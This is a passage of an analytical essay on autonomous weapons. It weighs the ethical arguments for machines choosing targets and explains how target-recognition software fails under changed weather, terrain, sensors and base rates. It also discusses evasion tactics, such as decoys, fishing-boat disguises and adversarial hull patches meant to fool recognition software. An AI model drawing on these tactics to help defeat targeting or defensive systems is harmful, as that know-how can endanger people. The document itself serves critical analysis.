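Strawser's principle has limits, some of which he wrote into it. The goal must be good, so an invading army can't appeal to the principle in the same way. The Brooklyn Rail (2016) makes a similar point, that the duty to keep soldiers from danger is less compelling when their objective is unjust. The safer method must also not wrong others. If a robot saves five soldiers but kills five more villagers than the soldiers would have, the army has moved the risk onto people who never agreed to bear it. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend the use of killer robots, but consider the crucial moral question to be whether the robots redistribute risk fairly. They think some would.

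Critics also worry that leaders will use force more often when it puts few of their own soldiers at risk. A government that expects no deaths on its own side may attack where it would otherwise have negotiated or done nothing. A Small Wars Journal article on remotely piloted aircraft discusses this as moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. Hall recounts that other critics, such as Jai Galliott, argue that drone warfare violates the rule of proportionality, properly understood.

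Some evidence supports this worry. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that it could continue its air campaign in Libya without approval from Congress, partly because the United States had no troops on the ground and its forces faced little danger of casualties. Many of the aircraft had pilots on board, so drones don't fully explain the low risk. The United States also carried out hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan, a country it never invaded. Nobody knows how many of those strikes it would have made with piloted planes, or whether it would have used something more destructive instead. The objection applies more to a powerful state that can choose its wars than to Ukraine, which was already fighting for its survival when it began to build these robots.

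Even where Strawser's argument succeeds, it mostly supports remote control, because an operator several miles from the trench is already much safer than the infantry. Autonomy adds a little protection, since enemy troops hunt drone operators and an operator who can launch a drone and leave is harder to find.

### Finishing the attack without a radio link

Jamming is a better reason for autonomy. A jammer drowns out the operator's signal with a stronger one on the same frequencies. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 metres, where a pilot most needs the video feed. If the drone locks onto the target from outside that range, the jammer has little effect because the drone no longer needs the pilot. This terminal guidance also helps when the signal takes two or three seconds to arrive and the target is a moving truck.

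CSIS estimates that this software raises the share of successful attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. That comparison doesn't show the large difference between pilots.

| Drone and pilot | Attacks that succeed | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Small attack drone, most missions | 10–15% | Operators interviewed by CSIS |
| Small attack drone, highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | Operators interviewed by CSIS |
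| Drone with terminal guidance | 70–80% | CSIS, in a study that draws on interviews |

The software would raise the success rate at least fourfold compared with a typical pilot. Compared with a highly skilled pilot, it would raise the rate by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7, based on the same figures. The software would therefore help most where good pilots are scarce.

Outsiders can't check the 70 to 80 percent success rate. They would need records of attacks with and without the software, against similar targets and under similar jamming, and armies rarely publish such records during a war. CSIS's interviewees included manufacturers, who have an interest in a high number. Units may also have saved their better drones for easier or more visible targets. "Success" is loosely defined too, since operators expect the drone to hit within a reasonable radius, so it may strike a tank without destroying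 it. It is believable that the software raises the success rate, because jamming defeats a drone that depends on a radio signal, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

Enthusiasts have exaggerated the gains further. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought that year to have AI guidance. Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that a million such drones, each three or four times as likely to hit, would increase killing power twelvefold. But if half of a fleet becomes three or four times as accurate and the fleet stays the same size, it scores only 2 to 2.5 times as many hits.

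The Ukrainian defence ministry has since run a test with published conditions. In September 2026 seven companies each had to fly a drone two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, according to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* on the Ukrainian site Censor.NET. Three attempts are weak evidence about any one product, since a drone that hits half the time would pass half the time. The published conditions mention no jamming, decoys or civilian cars, and no human pilots flew the same course for comparison. The ministry also said hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but without a starting number this could mean many more drones rather than better ones.

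Some drones can resist jamming without autonomy. They unroll a thin optical fibre behind them and send their video through it, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* that these now make up 70 percent of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break, but it lets the pilot watch the target until impact and turn the drone away if a child appears.

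The argument also applies more to finishing an attack than to choosing the target. With terminal guidance, the pilot has already marked the truck, but a drone that loses its link long before anyone has seen a target has to search for one itself. One expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops. He still expects operators to guide drones at least to the target area.

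### Reacting faster than people

An operator who has to approve every shot can approve only so many in a minute. If missiles, shells and drones arrive together, some may hit the ship or base before the operator has assessed them all. Defenders therefore have good reason to let a gun such as the Phalanx fire by itself.

American targeting doctrine now extends the argument well beyond ships. The version that officers approved in April 2026 predicts that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", NDTV reported. This prediction appears in a chapter on the future of targeting as a whole, so it isn't limited to shooting down missiles. The doctrine also tells commanders to avoid relying too heavily on AI without human oversight.

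Recent attacks on Ukraine support a narrower case, for software that steers interceptors. Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 drone uses speed and altitude to evade the cheap interceptors Ukraine depends on, according to *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026). In late September, President Zelensky said Ukraine was shooting down 55 percent of jet drones, according to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026). But a drone that crosses a large part of the country is in the air for many minutes, which gives a person enough time to approve an interception. Ukraine needs interceptors that can catch these drones, and software that steers the interceptors will help more than software that decides whether to launch them.

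A drone swarm could overload a guard who has to approve each shot. If thirty small drones reach a base within a minute, the guard has two seconds for each. Shephard's *US military tests AI-powered CUAS turret against drone swarms* reports that the American military has tested a turret called Edda for this purpose. When CSIS did its study, it found only small experiments with coordinated swarms in Ukraine, but thirty separately piloted drones would overload the guard just as well.

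Defenders can have this speed without handing every decision to the machine. An officer can switch on automatic fire when an attack begins, limit it to airborne objects approaching the base, and switch it off afterwards. Attackers on foot rarely require such a fast response. A man walking towards the perimeter gun from 300 metres away takes more than three minutes to reach it. He could shoot sooner, but his target would be a machine that its owners can accept losing.

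### Machines without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is convinced that robots can behave better than soldiers in war, though he doesn't expect them to behave perfectly. His argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* relies heavily on their ability to wait before firing. A frightened soldier who sees a figure in a doorway may shoot because hesitation could kill him. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so its designers can make it hold fire until it is more certain, even if the enemy destroys it first.

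Arkin gives several other reasons. Robots can carry better sensors than human eyes and quickly combine information from many sources. They need not feel anger or fear. They might also avoid what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, partly, it is thought, because its crew made this mistake. A robot working beside soldiers could also record what they do and report abuses, and its presence alone might deter some.

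His evidence on soldiers comes largely from the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), a survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 percent admitted needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking a noncombatant. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 percent of all respondents would have treated every noncombatant as an insurgent. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating people. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* also reported that misconduct increased with stress.

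Published accounts of the survey differ in detail. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports that 13 percent of the 1,320 soldiers admitted damaging property and 6 percent admitted hitting or kicking someone. Only 44 percent would have reported a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, while Arkin's version implies 55 percent. These are serious failings in either version, but troops mainly admitted to insults, kicks and broken property. Their answers don't show how often soldiers unlawfully shoot civilians, which is the rate an armed robot would have to beat.

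The same army also tried a cheaper remedy, ethics training. Between December 2007 and January 2008, officers in Iraq held 60- to 90-minute sessions in which soldiers watched clips from war films such as *Platoon* and discussed what the characters should have done. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade surveyed before the training with 421 surveyed about three months after it. Reports of needless damage to property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 percent, and the share of soldiers willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 percent. However, the study had no untrained comparison group, and the trained soldiers may have known which answers their superiors preferred. Violence in Iraq was also falling over those months, and heavy combat was the best predictor of misconduct in the study. Still, the result suggests that Arkin should compare his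 robots with well-trained soldiers, whose conduct may be considerably better than the 2006 figures suggest.

A robot without emotion would also lack mercy. Arkin's account of soldiers' failings cites a claim by S. L. A. Marshall, an American army historian, that only 15 percent of the infantrymen he asked about in the Second World War had fired at the enemy. Historians doubt Marshall's data. But if many soldiers did hold back from killing, then their feelings restrained them as well as driving them to abuses, and a robot would not have that restraint. Arkin also lists genocide, punishment and profit among the reasons armies kill civilians. Leaders often order such killings. Soldiers sometimes refuse, but a robot would refuse only if someone had programmed it to.

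Working at a distance does not solve the problem Arkin describes. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) points out that drone pilots far from the battlefield still suffer fatigue, distress and overload, which slow them down and cause mistakes. This gives Arkin some support. The article also warns of a "moral buffer", in which people feel less responsible because a machine stands between them and the killing.

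### The ethical governor

Arkin and his colleagues also designed and prototyped the ethical governor, software that sits between a robot's control system and its weapons and can block a shot. It is named after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe limits.

1. The control system proposes an action, such as firing a missile at a group of people.
2. The robot's recognition software supplies a label for the target, such as "combatant", and a certainty, written λ. The governor blocks the shot if λ is below a threshold, τ, that people set before the mission.
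3. The governor turns the available data into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark" and compares them with a stored list of prohibitions from the law of war and the mission's orders. A single match blocks the shot.
4. It then checks whether an order requires lethal force against this kind of target. If no order does, it blocks the shot.
5. It searches the available weapons and firing positions for a combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to others. The more important the target, the more harm the governor tolerates. If every combination exceeds the limit, it blocks the shot; otherwise it permits one.

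When the governor blocks a shot, it also reports which rule it applied to the planning software and the operator. The team tested the governor on a simulated aircraft. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers in a cemetery, inside the zone where it had permission to attack. The control system proposed to fire, but the governor blocked the attack because it treated the cemetery as a protected cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a place to drop a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, though it might kill the people in the taxi. The researchers had invented the weapons data and the limits on harm for the demonstration.

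All these checks depend on labels that the governor doesn't produce. It can compare λ with τ, but it can't check whether λ is justified. Suppose the people in the cemetery are villagers burying a relative, the map doesn't show the cemetery, and the recognition software labels them enemy soldiers with a certainty of 0.97. The governor will then correctly apply its rules for enemy soldiers to villagers. The designers acknowledged that they assumed accurate target recognition. Arkin lists distinguishing combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain, and better rules can't solve that problem.

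The governor is more convincing for prohibitions that depend on a place, because hospitals and schools don't move, so people can map them in advance. In 2026 the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school beside an Iranian naval base in Minab. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that software could check proposed targets against public maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. This check would be just as useful when a person chooses the target, so it is a better argument for adding a veto to weapons than for letting them fire on their own.

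### Keeping up with rivals

Suppose one side's drones can search for targets after losing their radio link and the other side's can't. The first army can jam every frequency and keep attacking, while its opponent's drones crash. A country that expects to face such an army has a reason to build similar weapons, even if it would rather nobody had them. If it builds them early enough, it may never have to use them, because a rival who expects an attack to fail has less reason to start one. *Cheap Drones, Expensive Lessons* (Sheehan, 2025) reports the related argument that democracies will fall behind China unless their governments and companies work together as closely as China's do.

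There is plenty of evidence that rivals are building armed robots. Russia and Ukraine have both tested drones that select targets. According to Zoria, Zelensky said Russian internal documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027. Governments have also abandoned limits on weapons when a neighbour didn't accept them. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

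This evidence shows a race, which can leave every participant worse off. Each side may shorten testing because the other might field its weapon first. Sheehan also lists a lower threshold for war and strategic instability among the risks. Automated forces could make a crisis harder to stop. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another. Exchanges can halt trading and cancel bad trades, but deaths would be irreversible if two countries' autonomous weapons began returning each other's fire on a disputed border.

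Robots can also calm a crisis. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Trump would have found it harder to hold back if a pilot had died. This example supports using unmanned aircraft, but it has little to do with whether they should choose their own targets. A country can also deter a rival without matching its weapons. For example, a base that can shoot down autonomous drones is a less worthwhile target for them.

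### Shooting at munitions and shooting at people

The argument from speed is strongest against incoming missiles and drones, because a few seconds' delay can be fatal and the target has nobody on board. Such a defence also protects the people behind it and threatens rivals less than a weapon that can cross a border. Jamming gives little reason for autonomy here, because a gun on a base can be connected to its operator by cable. Mistakes can still kill, as they did when Patriot batteries shot down friendly pilots in 2003. The case is therefore better for a short-range gun firing at small drones than for a missile battery in airspace that friendly aircraft use.

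The reasons for letting robots attack people are weaker or depend on technology that engineers have not yet developed. Remote control already keeps most of the soldiers out of danger. Jamming justifies letting a drone finish an attack on a target that a person has marked, but controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable can sometimes solve the same problem. Only Arkin's argument implies that civilians would be better off if machines chose human targets themselves, and it requires the machines to recognise who is a combatant. Police have even less reason to arm robots because they rarely face jamming, missile attacks or an arms race. Their main reason is the safety of their officers.

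The distinction is between uses more than products, because a gun like the Bullfrog can aim at both drones and people. A government that buys one to counter drone swarms has good grounds for letting it fire automatically into the sky, but would need a separate argument for letting it fire automatically at anything below the horizon.

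## How does a machine choose a target, and why do unfamiliar surroundings mislead it?

A weapon that selects its own targets turns sensor readings into a score and fires if the score passes a threshold people set beforehand. The score reflects how closely what the sensors detect resembles examples from the software's training. It can be badly wrong when the weather, terrain or camera differs from those in the examples, or when an enemy tries to fool the software. Even a correct score isn't enough to decide whether to fire, because a man correctly identified as carrying a rifle may be about to surrender.

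### From the camera to the shot

Suppose an officer has set the perimeter gun to fire on its own, and a farmer with a hoe over his shoulder walks towards the fence at dusk. The thermal camera measures the heat from each part of the scene and produces an image that shows the farmer as a bright shape, perhaps forty pixels high. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) notes that a damaged sensor can make the image blurred, blocky or noisy. After a hot day, the soil may also be almost as warm as the farmer, which makes his outline hard to see.

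A detector, the program that finds objects in an image, draws a box around anything that resembles what its makers trained it to find. It may draw a box around a warm rock, or miss a child walking behind a farmer. An image without boxes doesn't show that nobody is there. According to *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025), object detectors don't calculate the probability that an area is empty, so the gun has no estimate of the chance that it missed the child.

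A tracker links the boxes from one image to the next, so that the software treats them as the same man. If a soldier crosses the farmer's path, the tracker can swap their identities and give the farmer the soldier's score.

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition with imaging radar, identifies detection and classification as the two key stages. A classifier compares the contents of the box around a detected object with the target profile and gives each class on its list a score between 0 and 1. A short list makes classification difficult. If the only classes for people are "armed" and "unarmed", the software has to put a farmer holding a hoe in one of them, even if its training data included no hoes.

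The software next compares the score for "armed" with a threshold, say 0.9. Lowering the threshold lets fewer attackers through, but the gun then shoots more farmers.

The gun also checks whether the farmer is inside the area where it may fire, and whether the current time is within the permitted hours. The Pentagon's directive requires designs that confine each engagement to the time and place the commander intended, according to Blaze Media's *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026). A fixed gun can measure fairly accurately where it is aiming, but a drone whose satellite navigation is jammed may be over the wrong village. The limits can also be out of date. If the officer set them believing that the villagers had fled, and they have since returned for the harvest, the gun may shoot them without breaking any limit.

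If the farmer matches every criterion for a target, the gun fires. Its bullet arrives in about half a second, but an attack drone may take a minute to reach its target, long enough that a bus can pull up beside it.

Each program uses the previous one's result without checking it. The software finally compares a number such as 0.93 with the threshold, but that number doesn't show whether the sensor was damaged or the tracker swapped two people.

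### The same classifier in a village and at the front

The share of flagged people who are civilians depends on who is in the area as well as on how accurate the classifier is. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 95 percent of combatants and wrongly flags 2 percent of civilians. If a drone uses it to observe 1,000 people in a village, 20 of whom are combatants, it flags 19 combatants and about 20 civilians. If the same drone observes 1,000 people near the front, 500 of whom are combatants, it flags 475 combatants and 10 civilians.

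| | Village | Front |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants among 1,000 people | 20 | 500 |
| Combatants flagged | 19 | 475 |
| Civilians flagged | About 20 | 10 |
| Share of flagged people who are combatants | About 49% | About 98% |
| Share of all 1,000 people classified correctly | About 98% | 96.5% |

The last row shows the usual measure of accuracy, and by that measure the classifier does slightly better in the village. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 98 percent accuracy for a weapon that would shoot as many civilians as combatants if it fired at everyone it flagged. The classifier wrongly flags one civilian in 50 in the village, and that rate would have to fall to about one in 2,500 for 98 percent of the people it flags there to be combatants.

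Whether an autonomous weapon is tolerable therefore depends heavily on where an army uses it. The German research institute GIGA (2026) considers demilitarised zones the simplest setting, front lines harder, and cities the hardest, because fighters there live and move among civilians.

Blaze Media's opinion piece proposes controlling autonomous weapons with orders that air defence crews already use. Under "weapons free", crews may engage anything they haven't positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may engage only targets they have positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. The piece would allow the looser orders for an autonomous weapon attacking warships in the Taiwan Strait, but would require a human to authorise every engagement in the middle of Tehran.

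The village example supports varying the setting by place, but the commander then has to know roughly what share of the people in view are combatants. That share can change faster than his orders do, for instance when fighters leave a village and families come back. The article also calls identifying targets in the Strait "nearly trivial", which is too optimistic. The Strait is one of the world's busiest shipping routes. Many merchant ships would leave if war broke out, but an attacker could hide among the fishing boats that stayed.

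### How sure the weapon should be

Decision theory offers a rule for setting the threshold. Let p be the probability that the person in view is a lawful target, c_w the cost of a wrongful attack and c_m the cost of missing a real target. If the gun fires, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w, because the attack is wrongful with probability 1 − p. If the gun holds fire, the expected cost is p × c_m. Firing costs less only if

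p > c_w / (c_w + c_m)

If an army considers a wrongful attack nine times as bad as a missed target, the gun should fire only when the probability that its target is a combatant is above 0.9. If the army considers it 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. In the village, the probability that a flagged person is a combatant is about 0.49, so the gun should hold fire even if the army counts a dead civilian as no worse than a missed combatant. At the front, the probability is 0.98, which is above the 0.9 threshold but below 0.99.

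Nobody can measure how bad a wrongful killing or a missed target is, and many people would refuse to put a number on a life. But any threshold implies a ratio between the two harms, whether or not the people who set it have thought about it. An army that picks 0.9 because it sounds safe is treating one wrongful killing as being as bad as nine missed targets. Under this rule, the threshold should also vary with the situation, because missing a man who is about to throw a grenade into the guard room is far worse than missing one who is 300 metres from an expendable gun.

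### When the score is wrong

The rule depends on the true value of p, but the gun's software produces only a score. The score matches p if the software is calibrated. In the example from *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), calibrated predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80 percent of the time. Engineers usually check calibration under the conditions they trained the software for, and the scores are often poorly calibrated under other conditions.

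Suppose the classifier was calibrated on images in which half of the people were combatants. It then gives anyone it flags a 0.98 probability of being a combatant, which is correct at the front. In the village, the classifier is still 47.5 times as likely to flag a combatant as a civilian (95 percent against 2 percent), but civilians outnumber combatants 49 to 1, so the correct probability is about 0.49. Unless somebody adjusts the software for the village, it will still produce 0.98, and the gun will fire because that exceeds its threshold of 0.9. If a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed target, the expected harm from firing is about nine times that from holding fire. Like Arkin's ethical governor, the firing rule can't correct a wrong probability it receives from the software.

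Engineers can correct for a change in the share of combatants if they know the new share. Correcting the scores is harder when the images themselves have changed. Neural networks are often overconfident to begin with. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes one that judged whether an image contained a vehicle and gave scores too close to 0 and 1. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), researchers calibrated software that reads digits and then tested it on digits from a different collection. The average gap between its scores and its actual success rate rose from about 1.5 to 16 percentage points, even though reading digits is much easier than identifying combatants.

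Raising the threshold prevents some wrongful shots, but a threshold of 0.95 doesn't protect the farmer with the hoe if the software gives him a score of 0.99. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) identifies the same weakness in self-driving cars. Engineers who tune thresholds on images from the training conditions can't guarantee any particular rate of missed objects once the weather changes. The paper also cites an experiment in fog in which recalibration made the scores match the detector's actual accuracy more closely, but the detector still located objects less well than in clear air. A gun with recalibrated scores would fire at fewer farmers in fog, but it would also miss more attackers.

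### Changed weather, terrain and sensors

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained and tested and those in which it is used. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, describes a well-known example in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had developed a robot that was supposed to detect people. Its software was trained on US marines for a week, according to WashU's review of the book, *The AI battlefield* (2023). According to Business Insider, eight marines then placed the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to get close enough to touch it. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two giggled under a cardboard box, and one walked behind branches from a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight. Scharre explains that the software had learned to detect people walking.

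A neural network learns whatever separates the classes in its training images, even if that has nothing to do with the target. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested this with radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. Shaya trained a network on images from two simple landscapes, sandstone and bare soil, and then tested it on images from a factory site, a city and woodland. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025) changed the weather instead, training detectors on simulated aerial images of a city and testing them in mixtures of rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compared detectors trained on images from different thermal cameras.

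| Test | What changed | Measure | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaya | Terrain | Vehicles named correctly | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Ngu and colleagues | Weather | Detections that were correct | 75% | 16–50% |
| *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* | Camera | Detection score, from 0 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.46 |

Shaya also blanked out the vehicles and trained a network on what was left. On familiar terrain, the network identified the missing vehicle from its surroundings 75.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing. On new terrain, its accuracy fell to 6.9 percent. A network given only a square around each vehicle did better on new terrain than one given the whole image, but it was still right only 30.8 percent of the time. The background therefore explains part of the failure, but most of it remains after cropping. The squares included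 some ground, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining failure comes from the vehicle.

Accuracy also depended on the viewing angle. Networks classified 83 to 89 percent of vehicles correctly when Shaya trained and tested them at the same angle. Average accuracy fell to 57 percent when the radar pointed down 15 degrees more or less steeply than in training, and to 26 percent when the difference was 45 degrees. This could affect a weapon that identifies a vehicle from far away and then dives on it, because its view becomes steeper as it dives.

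Another of Shaya's results is more worrying for civilians. When the network had training images of most vehicles at the test angle but none of a few, it named those few correctly only 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent when it had no images of any vehicle at that angle. It mostly mistook them for the vehicles it had images of. An army is likely to collect many pictures of enemy trucks and few of local farmers' lorries, so its software could label a farmer's lorry as an enemy truck.

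Training on more varied images helps. In Ngu and colleagues' tests, detectors trained in one kind of bad weather coped better with mixtures of weather than the one trained in clear weather, with 40 to 63 percent of their detections correct. The researchers also added rules to catch implausible results, such as a pedestrian overlapping a vehicle. These rules raised the clear-weather detector's share of correct detections to between 54 and 65 percent, but made it miss a few more objects. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) found that collections of real photographs for drone detection contain hardly any visible rain, snow or fog, because bad weather can't be scheduled for filming. They produced 55,187 artificial images, and detectors trained with them missed fewer drones and raised fewer false alarms.

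These tests used public or simulated images. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of detectors trained on civilian pictures, using footage that a European defence project had filmed in France and Norway. It showed tanks, armoured vehicles, cars and people, some behind trees or in snow. The best detector scored 29.3 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. On a stricter version of the measure, none reached 10 for small objects seen from the air, which is how a person first appears on an attack drone's camera.

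The software only had to tell people from vehicles, not decide who was a soldier, so these numbers overstate how well it would choose targets. But it sometimes lost points for drawing a box that left out the barrel of a tank, which wouldn't matter much to a gunner. An army would also train its software on its own footage, which the researchers concluded was necessary. Militias and small states that download free software and have no such footage can expect results closer to the ones in this test.

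A larger network doesn't reliably solve the problem of unfamiliar surroundings. *SULAND v2* (2026), which tests software for finding landmines from drones and ground robots, found that larger versions didn't consistently hold up better on unfamiliar terrain. The detectors' ranking also changed, so the best one on familiar ground wasn't necessarily the best elsewhere.

A gun could be safer if software detected changed conditions and stopped it from firing. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) examines alarms for such changes that might run on board a drone, where computing power and time are limited. These alarms are not yet dependable. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), researchers gave the same 1,345 radar images to several networks of the same kind. One network's alarm marked about half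 of the images as unfamiliar and another's marked about nine in ten, yet the networks on average classified them very well. An alarm that goes off that often when nothing is wrong would stop the gun from firing much of the time, and its users would be tempted to turn the alarm off.

### Decoys and disguise

Fog makes recognition harder, and enemies also do so deliberately. They use camouflage to keep a weapon from recognizing real targets and decoys to make it attack false ones. An inflatable tank with a heater inside may be enough to attract an expensive missile. If the enemy sets it up beside an inhabited house, the strike may kill the people inside.

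Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, examined how attackers might disguise explosive boats to deceive the cameras that guard a port. He simulated patterned patches on the hull, designed to confuse the recognition software. The patches hid the boat in up to 29 percent of attempts, but in 420 tested configurations they never made the software label a hostile boat as harmless. A real fishing boat is an easier and better disguise than any patch, and using one requires no knowledge of the software. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, have used fishing boats in attacks in the Red Sea, and dummies on board can make an uncrewed boat look crewed.

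Reifschneider proposes comparing a boat's appearance with its movement, which an attacker can't easily hide from radar. The system raises an alarm if a boat that the camera labels a pleasure craft heads straight for the port faster than such boats normally do. In simulations, a check on how fast the boat was closing in caught 94 to 95 percent of direct attacks by supposed pleasure boats at 15 to 20 knots. Combined with a second check on speed, it wrongly flagged 4.9 percent of harmless traffic and 12.3 percent of real pleasure boats.

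Those are good results for a warning system, but they would be terrible for a gun that fired at every boat flagged. Among 1,000 harmless boats and one attacker, the checks would flag about 49 harmless boats, so roughly one alarm in fifty would be real. An enemy that attacks from fishing boats also gives the defenders a reason to suspect every fishing boat. If they lower the threshold for an alarm in response, the gun would fire on more harmless fishermen.

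### The same mistake in every copy

If one sentry mistakes a farmer's hoe for a rifle, another may recognize the hoe and stop the first from firing. Two guns with the same software and the same view will make the same mistake.

Suppose the drone in the village example may fire only if a second classifier, as good as the first, also flags the person. If the two make their mistakes independently, they will both flag only 2 percent of 2 percent of the civilians, or one in 2,500. They will both flag about 90 percent of the combatants, so about 98 percent of the people flagged by both will be combatants. But if the second classifier is a copy of the first and sees the same image, it will flag the same people, and about half of them will still be civilians.

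Real software falls between these extremes. Shaya's first network had been pretrained on photographs. He repeated his radar test with SARATR-X, which other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. Both networks relied on the background despite their different designs, SARATR-X slightly more. In Reifschneider's simulations, hull patches worked less often against a model whose design differed from the one the attacker had practised on. A different design therefore helps to some extent, but networks that learn from the same images can develop the same flaws. A different type of sensor is usually a better check, because paint that fools a camera doesn't affect a radar's measurement of speed.

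Shared errors can also turn one accident into many. A frightened soldier who mistakes a farmer for a fighter may kill him, but the soldiers in the next valley will judge for themselves. If a software update causes armed robots to mistake hoes for rifles, every robot that receives it will have the same fault. An enemy who finds a trick that works on one drone can likewise use it on the whole fleet.

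### What recognition leaves undecided

Even if the software correctly identifies a man with a rifle, he may be a farmer guarding his goats or a soldier who has decided to surrender. Engineers should train the software to recognise raised hands, but people also surrender by dropping their weapons or waving a shirt. The Russians who gave themselves up to Ukrainian robots in 2025 put up a cardboard sign. A soldier too badly wounded to fight, lying still with his rifle beside him, may look the same in a thermal image as a sniper waiting to fire.

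The absence of a weapon doesn't settle whether someone is a target either. Scharre once led a sniper team watching for Taliban fighters from a mountain on the Afghan border when a farmer spotted them. The team expected an attack, and someone came out of the village towards them, as he told Freethink's *Should war robots have "license to kill?"*. In his book *Army of None*, he explains that it was a girl of about five or six with some goats, who circled the team and seemed to be reporting its position by radio. Scharre believed the law of war might have allowed them to shoot her as a participant in the fighting, but nobody on the team suggested it. A classifier might have correctly labelled her as a child with a radio, but that label wouldn't have determined whether a weapon should fire.

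Recognizing a target also leaves out most of the information needed to judge whether an attack is proportionate. Software might identify an ammunition truck parked outside a clinic and count the people it can see nearby. But the truck's military value depends on facts the image doesn't show, such as whether the guns it supplies have run out of shells, or whether it will soon drive onto an empty road where an attack would endanger nobody else. The number of patients inside the clinic is also unknown, and detecting nobody at the windows doesn't show that the building is empty. A large AI model might take in more of this context than a simple classifier, but that doesn't settle whether it could be trusted to control a weapon.

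In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, argues that machines should not choose targets in close ground combat. He gives the example of a child crouching by the road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them.

Ramos's experience complicates the argument. In August 2009 his platoon had been fighting for twenty hours in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

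A human made that mistake with good equipment, experienced soldiers and three sources that agreed. The sources may not have been independent, since men who have just heard that the enemy is close are more likely to take movement for an enemy. Checking a classifier's output against a copy of the same classifier has the same problem. Ramos concedes that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. His story is therefore better evidence for giving a commander such software than for his claim that machines can never match human judgement. He says the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others believe that more data and computing power will close the gap, and he disagrees. One firefight can't settle that question, but Shaya's and Liezenga's results show that the gap is still wide for software that has to work in places it wasn't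 trained for.

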